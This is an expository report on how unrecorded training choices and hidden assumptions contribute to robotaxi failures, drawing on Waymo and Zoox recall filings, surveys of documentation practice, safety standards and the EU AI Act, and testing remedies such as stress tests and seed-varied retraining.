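A crash eight years later also involved information that the software failed to keep. On 8 May 2026, a car from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, approached an intersection where police officers were directing traffic by hand. *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, an AutoSpies blog post about the recall filing, reports that the car obeyed an officer's signal to stop, but crossing traffic then hid the officer. When the intersection looked clear, the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

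Waymo attributed the collision to software that did not adequately retain an officer's command while the officer was temporarily out of sight, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. The company linked no other collision to this fault. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* probably concerns the same event, although the published copy omits the exact date. It describes a collision at 8 mph in Austin, Texas, with property damage and no reported injuries.

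The software recognized the hand signal correctly, but it wrongly assumed that an officer stays visible for as long as the order applies. The published accounts do not describe how the software stores commands, so it is unclear whether this assumption came from a training choice. If an engineer wrote a rule that deleted the command, the fault lay in the surrounding software. But some networks take a fixed number of past frames as input. If such a network received the last five seconds and traffic hid the officer for six, the command would have disappeared from its input. In that case the history length, a hyperparameter, would have contributed to the crash.

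### A pickup that did not move the way it pointed

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car approaching from behind in that lane hit the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. In its recall filing for the 444 affected vehicles, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo reported low relative speeds and no injuries, and said the software may have predicted the pickup's motion wrongly. Waymo (2024) was more definite in a separate account, attributing the wrong prediction to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks.

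The failed assumption was evidently that a vehicle moves roughly along its own length. Suppose a truck tows a pickup at 10 m/s, with the pickup angled 20 degrees from the direction of travel. Software that predicted motion along the pickup's own axis would place it almost 7 metres to the side after two seconds, well outside the lane, when it would still be in front of the car.

Waymo did not disclose whether it had trained the predictor on data or written it by hand. If it was a trained network, the case would resemble the earlier example of the two sensors that always agreed, because a vehicle's orientation and recent movement nearly always indicate the same direction in ordinary traffic. The two cues differed for the towed pickup, and a network that relied more on recent movement might have predicted its path correctly. This is only an inference, but Waymo could test it by retraining the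 predictor and replaying the recordings of both collisions.

The second collision also shows how errors can occur together. A second human driver might well have noticed what the first had missed, but the second Waymo car presumably ran the same software as the first.

More ordinary traffic can also cause wrong predictions. A year later, Zoox, another robotaxi company, recalled software that, according to Car Complaint Data's summary, could make an inaccurate prediction when another vehicle slowly approached from the side and stopped. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) lists 270 affected units. Drivers do this at junctions every day, so a shortage of training examples is a less obvious explanation than it is for the pickup.

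### A new predictor and an old rule

Waymo's school-bus recall shows how changing one component can break an assumption in another. U.S. drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too early. Waymo explained the sequence of events in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles.

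Waymo's software already had features that kept a car from holding up "priority vehicles", which included public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released an update that changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. The updated software sometimes concluded that the waiting car was in the way of the school bus or another priority vehicle, and the older features then made the car drive past the bus. Waymo knew of 12 police citations related to this behaviour and of no collisions. Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026).

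The rule depended on the assumption that a prediction of "in the way" would still mean what it meant when engineers wrote the rule. Testing the new predictor by itself might have shown an improvement. After retraining a component, engineers therefore need to repeat stress tests on both the component and all software that uses its output.

Of these cases, this one comes closest to implicating a training choice. The behaviour appeared only with the new release, which gives a rough before-and-after comparison. But the release may have contained other changes, and it reached most of the fleet in mid-September, when the school year had just begun and cars were meeting more school buses. The evidence goes beyond timing, because Waymo's engineers traced the steps that led to the behaviour. It is unclear from the filing whether the "changes to the method" were new training data, a new architecture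 or new hand-written code.

Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November 2025, but the illegal passes continued. In one case in Austin, a Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" According to the NTSB, the assistant, who was in Michigan, wrongly answered "No", and the car passed the bus while its stop arms were still out.

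A year after the update, NHTSA began examining whether the update had failed. Most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The fault in the first filing therefore can't fully explain why Waymo cars passed school buses.

### Floods, closed lanes and smoke

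On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as slowing but not stopping for such water on faster roads. The failed assumption, that slowing down was enough, was probably in the planning software.

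As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes the same day to keep its cars from driving at times and in places with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads. In effect, the operational design domain now included what had been an implicit assumption, that the car would not meet a flood it had to stop for. Flooding is then less of a danger to the car, as long as the weather forecast and the map are right.

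Waymo's account of its freeway incidents is harder to interpret. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones. On 18 May, seven more entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between cones. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed the problem to giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". The first would be a fault in how the software ranks dangers, while the second would be a recognition fault, which could come from gaps in the training data or in the list of classes. We can't tell from this wording how many of the cars had each fault.

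Waymo released an update in June that addressed both, but its cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, and three more times on 9 November. None of these 11 incidents caused a collision or an injury. Tiền Phong reports that the first eight cars did not correctly recognise lanes closed by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles. California barred Waymo from its freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway driving in the rest of the country. It also recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

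In June 2026, an unoccupied Zoox vehicle drove into a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke. It braked hard, tried to steer away, stopped, and then reversed out under remote guidance. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the software "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke". The filing also mentions that nobody had yet put out cones. The software may have relied on cones to recognize a closed area, but Zoox did not say so. The Star's *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) adds that NHTSA had documented multiple cases of robotaxis driving into active emergency scenes.

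### Could an investigation find a training choice?

None of these accounts traces harm to an inductive bias, a hyperparameter or a random seed. Such causes may be rare in deployed vehicles, or investigators may have no means of finding them.

The cases offer some support for the idea that defects in a trained network rarely cause failures in use. In the flood case, the software identified the danger, and in the intersection case, the software at first recognised the police order to stop. Training the recognition network with a different random seed would probably not have helped in either case. Commercial systems also combine several sensors with rules and remote assistants, so a defect in one network does not necessarily determine what the car does.

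A company may repair only one of the faults that caused a failure. Uber repaired its software's use of tracking history, but that flaw mattered in Tempe because the classifier kept changing its output. If the classifier had recognised the woman as a pedestrian throughout, the same software could have predicted that she would cross. The crash would not have happened without both faults, and the one in the use of tracking history was easier to describe and fix.

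The records also contain little information about training. NHTSA's form has a field for a description of the cause, but it is blank or marked "not reported" in the filings on the towed pickup, the school buses, the flooded road, the construction zones and the smoke. Some of these filings describe part of the mechanism in another field. Zoox spent more than two weeks investigating the smoke incident and discussed its root causes with NHTSA, but the filing does not include them. The form also has fields for a part number, a size and a supplier, which suit a physical part such as a brake hose better than a training choice such as a loss function. After the towed-pickup filing, NHTSA required Waymo to send an amended version with the component's part number, name and description.

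A company can file without admitting a defect. Before filing in March 2025, Zoox had told NHTSA that, in its preliminary view, neither of the two issues was a defect. Zoox said it filed because of NHTSA's position and to promote transparency.

The NTSB had much better access in Tempe, where Uber gave the investigators a comprehensive dataset of the trip and a playback of the sensor information. These data record what the system did, such as changing a class from "vehicle" to "other", but they can't show whether a network trained with another loss, resolution or seed would have made the same change.

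To find that out, investigators would need to retrain the classifier, which requires the training data and the code. They could then run the retrained classifier on the sensor recordings from the crash. This would work well for Tempe, because the SUV hardly changed its speed or direction until the last second and a half. Before then, a different classification would have left the recordings almost the same, unless the SUV had reacted to it.

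Suppose they trained 20 versions that differed only in the random seed. If 12 of them consistently recognised the woman as a pedestrian and 8 did not, the seed would have affected the outcome. If all 20 failed, they could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 14% of seeds would have succeeded. They would then look for the cause by changing the things the versions shared, such as the data, the architecture or the list of classes, one at a time.

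The Volvo simulation was a related experiment that tested what would have happened with a different braking system. Volvo could do this because it had its own system to run on a reconstruction of the crash. A retraining experiment needs similar help from the developer. Companies such as Waymo and Zoox could presumably run one internally, and may have done so, but the filings contain no such results.

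The absence of training choices from the reports is therefore weak evidence that such choices rarely contribute to failures. Suppose there are ten investigations, each with only a 2% chance of identifying a training choice that contributed to the failure. If training choices contributed to half of all failures, the chance that none of the ten reports would mention one is 90%. If they contributed to only 5% of failures, it is 99%. These chances are so close that finding no mention in ten reports barely helps distinguish between the two rates. If investigations identified such choices 80% of the time, the chances would be 0.6% and 66%, and finding no mention would be strong evidence that training choices rarely contribute to failures.

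The 2% is invented, but these records contain no evidence that the true figure is high. Limited access and missing experiments are enough to explain why no report names a training choice. The retraining experiments and driving simulations described earlier are better evidence that such choices can cause failures, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens on public roads.

### What the cases cannot count

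A case report describes a failure but seldom gives the number of times it could have happened. Waymo reported 13 entries into freeway construction zones in its first filing on the problem. Calculating a rate would also require the number of such zones its cars had approached. Thirteen entries would indicate a basic inability to handle these zones if the cars had approached 100 of them, but a rare error if they had approached a million.

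Even when the number of trips is known, a single accident may not tell us much about the risk. Uber's vehicles had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times when the woman died. If each trip carried the same independent risk, the 95% confidence interval for the risk of a death per trip would run from about one in 2 million to one in 9,000. The estimate is also biased upwards, because people looked up the number of trips on this route after a death had occurred there.

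Earlier accidents gave little warning. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber recorded 37 other crashes and incidents with its vehicles in autonomous mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test vehicle. Studying those 33 might have revealed nothing about how Uber's software classified a person with a bicycle. Operators who took over in time may also have prevented crashes that would have exposed the problem.

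Whether a failure rate is high also depends on what it is compared with. In the Austin case with the remote assistant, six vehicles in total passed the stopped school bus. Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers pass school buses before it decided on the recall, but the filing doesn't give those rates. Waymo says its cars cause fewer injuries than comparable human drivers. That could be true despite these defects, because a system can be safer on average and still fail in situations that people handle easily.

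To measure the effect of a training choice, a company could send a version with only that choice changed to a randomly selected half of its fleet and compare the two halves over the same weeks. Comparing the fleet with human drivers would not isolate that effect.

Near misses are the hardest to count, because often only the company can detect them. In the first known school-bus event of Waymo's recall, on 22 September 2025, a car slowed to 5 mph and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. The police issued no citation, and Waymo found the event through its own monitoring. Zoox searched its own records and concluded that its smoke incident was the only one of its kind, but that conclusion depends on which incidents it counted as the same kind. The search might have missed a vehicle that drove through thinner smoke without braking.

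## What developers write down, and what standards and law require

Recall filings leave out most training choices, but an investigator could still find them if the developers recorded them. Most such records are confidential, so the available evidence about them comes from research papers, public code and interviews with engineers.

### Assumptions in 104 research papers

Li and colleagues surveyed 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024 and counted the assumptions that researchers state. They define an assumption as the link between a result on paper and a claim about a real system. Of the papers, 43 are about verification, 36 about control and 25 about runtime assurance (methods that check and protect a system while it operates).

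Li and colleagues searched each paper for phrases such as "assume", "subject to" and "provided that", and extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. They gave every assumption at least one of 14 tags, adjusting the tags until they fitted all the cases, and grouped the tags into four categories. They coded a sample of 10 to 20% twice to check consistency. An assumption could have several tags, so the shares below are out of 637 tag assignments.

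| Category | Share | Typical subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | 53.8% | How the model simplifies the system, how accurate it is, properties of neural networks |
| External constraints | 19.0% | Surroundings, human behaviour, faults, borrowed tools such as simulators |
| Physical | 18.7% | Physical dynamics, limits of the actuators, starting state, timing |
| Interface and estimation | 8.5% | Sensors and perception |

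Two of the four modelling tags concern neural networks directly. Together they make up 4.0% of all tags, or about 25 of 637, while the other two make up 35.5% and 14.3%. The total also includes assumptions about systems that may contain no network, so 4.0% is not the share of networks with stated assumptions. But Li and colleagues found explicit assumptions about neural networks rare even under guarantees of safety and performance, where networks are common. Most papers treated a network like any other smooth function.

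The few explicit ones typically described a property of training, such as regularisation, or a Lipschitz bound, which limits how strongly the output can react to the input:

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \leq L\,\|x - x'\|$$

If a steering network has a bound of 2 degrees per metre, an error of 10 centimetres in the car's estimated position changes the steering by at most 0.2 degrees. But networks that satisfy the same bound can still behave differently. In the earlier example of two speed sensors, the estimators with weights (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0) both satisfy a bound of $L = 1$, but only the first halves its estimate of the closing speed when the second sensor fails.

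Li and colleagues make four recommendations:

- Researchers should state whether a guarantee depends on the system's starting state and, if so, how large the set of permitted starting states is.
- They should state what they require of sensors and perception, such as a maximum delay or a minimum detection rate, and show how the results change when they relax these requirements.
- They should report basic figures for any network, such as a Lipschitz bound, calibration errors or the limits of its operating domain. Benchmarks should include variants in which only the network changes.
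- They should report uncertainty in a standard form.

The variants in the third recommendation would extend the retraining experiments to formal guarantees, showing whether a guarantee that holds with one network fails with another.

The standard form in the fourth has two levels of probability:

$$\Pr_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\Pr_{\Omega}[\text{guarantee}] \geq 1 - \alpha\right] \geq 1 - \delta$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ stands for chance in collecting the data and $\Omega$ for chance while the system runs. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, at least 95% of the datasets that a team might have collected would give a system whose guarantee holds on at least 99% of runs. Training also depends on a random seed. A team that expects to retrain its component would have to include the seed in the outer probability, or the guarantee would cover only the particular network it trained.

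The survey is limited to research papers that claim guarantees and does not cover companies' internal files. Li and colleagues warn that their sample probably under-represents deployed systems and that some omissions may be due to page limits. A carmaker may have written down things that no researcher would publish, or may have written down less than the papers do.

### Settings that nobody chose

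An engineer can make a training choice without knowing it. In PyTorch, a library for neural networks, the Adam optimiser applies no weight decay unless the engineer asks for it. A variant called AdamW applies a weight decay of 0.01 by default, and in Keras, another library, the default for AdamW is 0.004. An engineer who switches optimisers or libraries may therefore change the weight decay even though the team's own code never sets it. In the bracket experiment described earlier, weight decay helped determine which rule a network followed on unfamiliar strings.

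Researchers often leave hyperparameters at their default values. *Exploring Hyperparameter Usage and Tuning in Machine Learning Research* (Simon, Kolyada and colleagues, 2023) analysed 2,000 code repositories and their accompanying research papers. Most of the hyperparameters available in the libraries were still at their defaults, and researchers had set the others to constant values. The tuning in the code also differed greatly from the tuning reported in the papers. *High Per Parameter* (2022) describes keeping software defaults as common practice when nobody has prior knowledge of better values.

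Reporting is often incomplete outside computer science too. *The role of hyperparameters in machine learning models* examined 64 articles in three leading political science journals. Of these, 36 did not report their hyperparameter values, and only 13 fully described both the values and the tuning method.

Poor tuning can distort research on testing. A badly tuned network makes more errors, so a method for finding errors looks better than it is. *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing* (2023) found 12 papers on such methods whose authors had not tuned their hyperparameters or did not mention doing so.

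These studies cover academic practice. Suppliers of aircraft software must follow stricter record-keeping rules, so the percentages may not apply to them. But academic researchers and suppliers use similar libraries, and both can overlook a default setting just as easily.

Engineers can sensibly save time by leaving some hyperparameters at their defaults. In *Importance of Tuning Hyperparameters of Machine Learning Algorithms*, Weerts, Müller and Vanschoren (2020) tested on 59 datasets whether doing so made performance worse by more than a tolerable amount. For particular hyperparameters it did not, and in some cases the default did better than a search with a limited number of attempts.

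However, developers have no reason to examine a setting that barely affects the score. The retraining experiments found networks with nearly equal scores that behaved very differently on unfamiliar inputs. Therefore, even when developers leave some settings untuned, as the findings of Weerts and colleagues justify, they should still record them.

### Tests that share the assumption

For *Automotive Perception Software Development*, Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues (2023) interviewed 19 people in the Swedish car industry, from three carmakers, a supplier and an annotation company. Development teams try to use simulation for both training and validation, because it is cheaper than driving and can supply rare events. Validation in the same simulator can't reveal a condition that the simulator leaves out, as with the icy road in the earlier braking example.

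Real recordings can have the same weakness. One interviewee described writing Word documents that specify the distribution and quantity of the data to collect. If the training and test sets both follow such a document, any condition its author forgot will be missing from both.

Keeping the test data secret does not solve this. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a University of York method for building an assurance case for a learned component. Under AMLAS, the people who verify a network must keep their data from its developers. For critical components, the two groups may need to come from different teams or organisations, or use data from different hospitals.

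Keeping the test data secret stops developers from tuning a network to it. But if developers and testers both collect their images by day, even a secret test will not reveal that the network needs daylight. Testing a medical network on data from another hospital can reveal more, if that hospital differs from the first in a condition the network depends on.

### Knowledge split between companies

A carmaker often buys a perception component from a supplier, who may have hired another company to label the images. One of the people Heyn and colleagues interviewed said that carmakers normally see a supplier's development details only in on-site reviews, because the details are the supplier's intellectual property. Suppliers, in turn, receive requirements with little detail about training. One interviewee's customers had asked for a component that would "never miss a single pedestrian, ever".

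Labelling adds choices that both companies may miss. An interviewee described hundreds of annotators who had interpreted the instructions differently, so they gave the same type of object different classes in different images. The team considered this a bigger problem than bounding boxes that were two pixels off. A network trained on such labels learns an average of the annotators' interpretations, and the carmaker may never see the instructions.

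Lewis, Bellomo and Ozkaya (2021), in *Characterizing and Detecting Mismatch in Machine-Learning-Enabled Systems*, asked 20 practitioners for cases in which someone had made a wrong assumption about part of a system and information from a colleague would have prevented the problem. The interviews produced 140 cases and 232 missing pieces of information. About 36% of the missing pieces concerned the trained model, and 14% of these, or roughly 12 of the 232, were decisions, assumptions, limitations and constraints. Test cases and specifications were each missing slightly more often.

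One software engineer moved models from the programming language R to other languages and found that the models behaved strangely, because R and Python handle decimal numbers differently. The original developers had relied on R's arithmetic, probably without thinking of it as an assumption.

Lewis and colleagues also asked 31 practitioners what people most need to share about a model. The 16 data scientists put evaluation results such as accuracy first. The 10 software engineers rated three things equally: test cases, help with interpreting the output, and the model's decisions, assumptions and limitations. The groups were small and the researchers recruited them through their own contacts, but the difference is plausible. Software engineers, who build the rest of the system, also want to know what the evaluation results depend on, while the data scientists who know the training choices consider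 the results the most important thing to share.

The figures probably understate the number of hidden assumptions. Lewis and colleagues excluded problems internal to data science, such as choosing the wrong model parameters. They counted only information that somebody could have shared, so their results could not include assumptions that nobody had noticed.

### Daylight in words and in pixels

Developers write an operational design domain in human concepts, such as "daylight" and "urban roads", but a network receives only numbers. Direct sun at noon gives about 100,000 lux, and a clear sunset about 400. A reviewer may accept "daylight" for both, although noon is about 250 times brighter. The network's input also depends on the camera's exposure, which "daylight" does not specify.

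The practitioners whom Heyn and colleagues interviewed cared more about whether the content of images was varied and correct than about physical properties such as contrast, resolution and brightness. But even variety was hard to define. One interviewee asked how to tell whether a dataset contained not only enough children but "enough variety of children". Even with a list of the children's ages and clothes, an engineer would not know whether the network relies on the brightness of the pavement behind them.

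The design domain may also be a product of the development work. An interviewee described a loop in which engineers find conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, restrict the function to avoid them, and repeat this until the remaining conditions are acceptable. The final domain's restrictions then reflect the problems that engineers found, and may not cover conditions that never came up in testing.

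Translating numbers back into words is just as difficult. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a network can be proved to give the same answer for an image when each pixel changes by less than 0.06, but that users learn little from this about how it handles rain. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this limit is about 15 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image. The camera in the earlier example, which delivered half the expected brightness, would lower a pixel from 120 to 60, which is four times the limit, so the proof would be correct but would not apply.

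### What AMLAS puts on record

AMLAS is voluntary guidance, but it is unusually specific about training. Developers who follow it keep a model development log in which they document and justify all key decisions, including the choice of tools such as PyTorch, and explain how these decisions affect performance or robustness. The assurance case must then show that the type of model suits the task, that the developers tuned its parameters appropriately and that their process was sound.

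In one example log entry from Hawkins and colleagues, developers stop training once the loss has stayed within a small range for 10 iterations, to avoid overfitting. An investigator who found this entry could repeat the training with 20 iterations. But the entry leaves out the assumption behind that reason, which is that the point where the loss settles is also a good stopping point for conditions outside the development data. The two-sensor example showed how that assumption can fail.

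Developers record assumptions more directly at the deployment stage. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an object classifier whose developers assume, based on the sensors, past uses and the available data, that it will operate only in good light. The developers have to write this down, since the classifier may not meet its safety requirements in low light. They must also check that the key assumptions hold during operation and plan for cases where they don't. For example, a car could measure the light level and hand control back to the driver when it gets too dark.

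The assumptions at this stage concern the system and its surroundings, such as light or computing power, while the log covers decisions made in training. Both can omit an assumption about the surroundings that a training decision introduced, such as a dependence on one camera's brightness. The random seed may also go unrecorded, because developers are asked to justify key decisions and few would consider the choice of seed a decision.

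### Hazards from accurate outputs

*Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) starts from the hazard instead of the development process. It classifies a component's dangerous outputs by whether the developers expected such performance and whether the output was accurate. An output counts as accurate if it is close to the true value or, where none exists, to the best value under the training objective. The table gives the paper's examples.

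| | Accurate output | Output with error |
|---|---|---|
| Expected performance | The network correctly locates lane markings that roadworks have made invalid, and the car follows them | Sensor errors make the edge of the lane seem further away than it is, and the car leaves the lane |
| Unexpected performance | An aircraft banks left, the best action according to its training, when the rules require both aircraft to bank right | The network misses a pedestrian in dark clothing against a dark background |

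The left-hand column is the more unusual part of the scheme. A held-out test would count the detected lane markings as correct, so a better score could not remove the hazard. The developers would need to change the labels or the objective, or use another part of the system to recognise roadworks.

Smith and colleagues trace the four modes to inadequate data, training objectives that ignore safety limits, assumptions made in building the model, and insufficient validation. They also provide a template for arguing that developers have dealt with each cause. The scheme therefore covers the loss function, which many checklists of driving conditions would not. An analyst would have to add the seed and unchanged defaults as possible causes, because the scheme does not single them out.

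### Standards for cars and aircraft

The main standards for automated driving deal less directly with training. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even though no part has broken, such as a camera seeing poorly in fog. Developers look for the conditions that trigger these hazards and try to reduce both known and unknown dangerous scenarios. The resulting record can show that a detector fails in fog without showing whether the loss function, the resolution or the data is the cause.

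UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, is built around the assurance case, the makers' argument that their product is safe. It sets out what the argument has to address and largely leaves the choice of technology to the makers. Training settings matter if the argument relies on them, so a reviewer may have to ask why the argument would still hold after retraining.

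ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies to AI in road vehicles. It covers safety requirements for AI components, the dataset life cycle, the choice of AI technology and development measures, and the assurance argument. Its scope therefore includes the design of the network as well as driving conditions. It gives a team a natural place to explain its architecture, but the team would still have to decide whether a default weight decay needs explaining.

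Aviation engineers have discussed the details of training for several years. A group from Airbus, Thales, Renault and other companies wrote *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), which lists the choices behind a learned component: how to collect data, which inputs and which family of functions to use, how to search that family, and how to measure loss and performance. The group writes that each choice introduces biases inherent to learning. It also calls learning algorithms "fundamentally stochastic", unlike conventional software, whose behaviour follows from its instructions.

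They divide the resulting error into three parts. One comes from the limits of the chosen family of functions, one from having only a sample of data, and one from an optimiser that fails to find the best function for that sample. This gives engineers a place to record the effect of the optimiser and, indirectly, the seed. But each part measures only how far the network is from a better one. Networks trained from different seeds can have errors of equal size and still fail on different inputs.

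The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) goes furthest into these details. Under the 2024 edition of its concept paper on machine learning, applicants must set out requirements for the learning process that cover the model family, the learning algorithm, the loss function, the training hardware and software, the hyperparameters and the strategy for setting the initial weights. The hyperparameters include optimiser settings, and defaults are covered too if the applicant lists every hyperparameter instead of only those somebody changed. The strategy for drawing initial weights doesn't determine the actual draw, as the seed does, but an applicant who describes it has at least acknowledged that chance plays a part.

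### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes some of this a legal requirement for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 10 requires the management of training, validation and test data to cover relevant design choices, data preparation, and assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure and represent. Under this rule, developers in the pneumonia study described earlier would have had to state what a positive label meant, which could have exposed the difference in labelling between the hospitals.

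Annex IV requires providers to describe, in the technical documentation, their key design choices with the rationale and assumptions behind them, what they designed the system to optimise, and how they used pretrained systems from other companies. These requirements clearly cover the loss function and pretrained weights. Annex IV does not name seeds or optimiser settings, so a provider could argue that an untouched default is not a key design choice. Evidence that the setting changes a component's behaviour would make this argument much harder to defend.

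Article 10 and Annex IV of the Act do not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own EU safety laws. However, the EU has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties in full to AI in medical devices that need approval by an outside body.

The duties are also not yet in force. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

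### Can anyone list what nobody has noticed?

All these instruments depend on developers knowing which assumptions to write down. A team can document its reliance on daylight if it has thought of it, but a form with a box for "assumptions" won't make anyone think of a pickup towed at an angle. Ruchkin's *Rigorous Assumption Engineering for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, the summary of a research project on this problem, says that engineers struggle to understand and formalise their assumptions when working with black-box learning and large datasets. More paperwork could even do harm if a long list of obvious assumptions persuaded a reviewer that the list was complete.

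This objection holds for assumptions, but much less for choices. A team that doesn't know what assumptions its weight decay introduces can still record that the value was 0.01. A program can save every setting, including defaults, along with the seed, library versions and exact data split. It should also save the trained weights, since rounding differences on parallel hardware can make two runs with the same seed diverge.

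Some tools also search for assumptions without relying on anyone's memory. UACFinder, published by Zhicheng Fu and colleagues in 2020, searches design models of medical systems for elements that often contain unspecified assumptions, such as constants. A constant is easy to find even if the person who chose it has forgotten why. The same idea would apply to a training configuration, which consists largely of constants.

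Once a team has listed its choices, it can vary them. Suppose a pipeline has 12 settings, each with one reasonable alternative. Changing one setting at a time gives 13 pipelines including the original, and training each with five seeds takes 65 runs. Testing every combination would take 4,096 runs even with one seed each, so the team would have to accept that it may miss some interactions between settings. These interactions can matter. In the bracket experiment, the effect of weight decay depended on the number of layers.

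The team can run all 65 networks on unlabelled recordings from the road and inspect the images on which they disagree, without knowing in advance which assumption it is looking for. If networks with different input resolutions disagree mostly about distant signs, the team has found an assumption about distance that it had not written down.

This method fails in two situations. First, the variants may agree on every available recording, as the two-sensor estimators did until a sensor failed, so the team also needs inputs that break the usual pattern. Second, all the variants may share the same assumption. If every training image shows a road by day, 65 networks may make the same mistake at night, and their agreement would look like evidence that they are right. The team can find such an assumption only by changing the data or testing under new conditions.

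Records can also help detect a violated assumption. Lewis and colleagues propose describing data and models in machine-readable form so that a tool can compare the descriptions. If a supplier recorded that its training images had a mean brightness of 120, and images from the carmaker's new camera averaged 60, a program could report the conflict before the car left the factory. Neither company would have to understand how the network uses brightness, but the supplier would have to share the number.

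None of these surveys and interviews measured whether teams with fuller records have fewer accidents. The case for documentation is that it allows further work, such as the retraining experiment suggested earlier for the Tempe crash.

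## Tests of remedies: stress tests, built-in constraints and run-time monitors

A complete record of training choices helps a team find the assumptions behind them, but those assumptions can still fail. Before deployment, a team can test the network under harder conditions, retrain it to see how much its behaviour depends on chance, or build a required behaviour into its design. In operation, a monitor can warn that an output is unreliable. Each remedy adds assumptions, and some monitors depend on the training choices they are supposed to check.

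### Stress tests derived from requirements

In the process Hodge and colleagues describe, engineers start from the hazards of the whole system and work out what each learned component must do to avoid them. Independent testers then probe the limits of the trained network. If it fails, the developers collect more data or redefine the requirements.

A tester derives a stress test by finding conditions that a requirement covers but the held-out images don't. For the traffic-sign detector, the requirement might be to read speed limits in any weather within the operational design domain. The tester would collect pictures of muddy signs, pictures of signs against a low sun and greenish pictures of 30 signs, and set a separate pass mark for each group, because good results in sunshine could hide bad ones in fog if only the average had to pass.

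Each condition needs enough test cases to bound the network's error rate. If the network handles $n$ independent cases without an error, the team can be 95% confident that its error rate is below $p$ once $(1-p)^n \leq 0.05$. That takes 299 cases for an error rate of 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Testing twenty conditions at the 1% level therefore takes 5,980 cases. Because the cases must be independent, 30 frames of the same signpost count as little more than one case.

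There is good evidence that stress tests find defects. In experiments by D'Amour and colleagues, stress tests revealed differences between networks that the held-out test could not distinguish. There is weaker evidence that passing a stress test makes a product safer, because the test relies on its altered inputs resembling those the product will meet in use. An artificially darkened photograph, for instance, lacks the headlight glare of a real road at night.

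Repeated use also weakens a stress test. If developers keep retraining until the network reads every greenish 30 sign, they have tuned it to that tint, and a camera that gives images a bluish tint may still confuse it. This is another reason for the AMLAS rule that testers keep their data from the developers.

### Retraining as a routine check

A team can make the retraining experiments a routine check by rerunning the final training pipeline with several seeds and with other values of the settings it doubts most, then running the stress tests on every resulting network.

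A few seeds will reveal only common problems. If 20% of seeds produce a dangerous network, five runs have a 67% chance of including at least one, and it takes 14 runs to reach 95%. Five runs also give only a rough idea of the spread in scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one.

The team can then ship the network that did best. The best of ten draws from a bell curve is about 1.5 standard deviations above average. For the large ImageNet network described earlier, whose scores on low-contrast images had a standard deviation of 1.9 points, that would be a gain of almost 3 points. Part of the best network's lead may be luck, so the team needs to test it on a fresh set of stress images before reporting its score. The procedure takes ten training runs instead of one, and the team has to repeat it whenever it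 changes the pipeline.

If all ten networks fail, picking a winner is pointless, and the team has to change the data or the design.

### Constraints built into the model

A designer can sometimes rule out a failure instead of testing for it. The earlier speed estimator took a weighted sum of two sensor readings, and a dead sensor could make it badly underestimate the closing speed. Suppose the designer replaces the sum with the larger reading:

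$$\hat{v} = \max(x_1, x_2)$$

If either sensor fails and reads 0, the estimate stays at the correct 10 m/s, whatever the random seed. However, with noise of 0.1 m/s in each reading, the typical held-out error is 0.10 m/s, compared with 0.07 for the average of the two sensors. A team that selects by held-out score would therefore reject the safer design. The constraint also depends on broken sensors reading too low, so a sensor stuck at 40 m/s would make the car brake unnecessarily.

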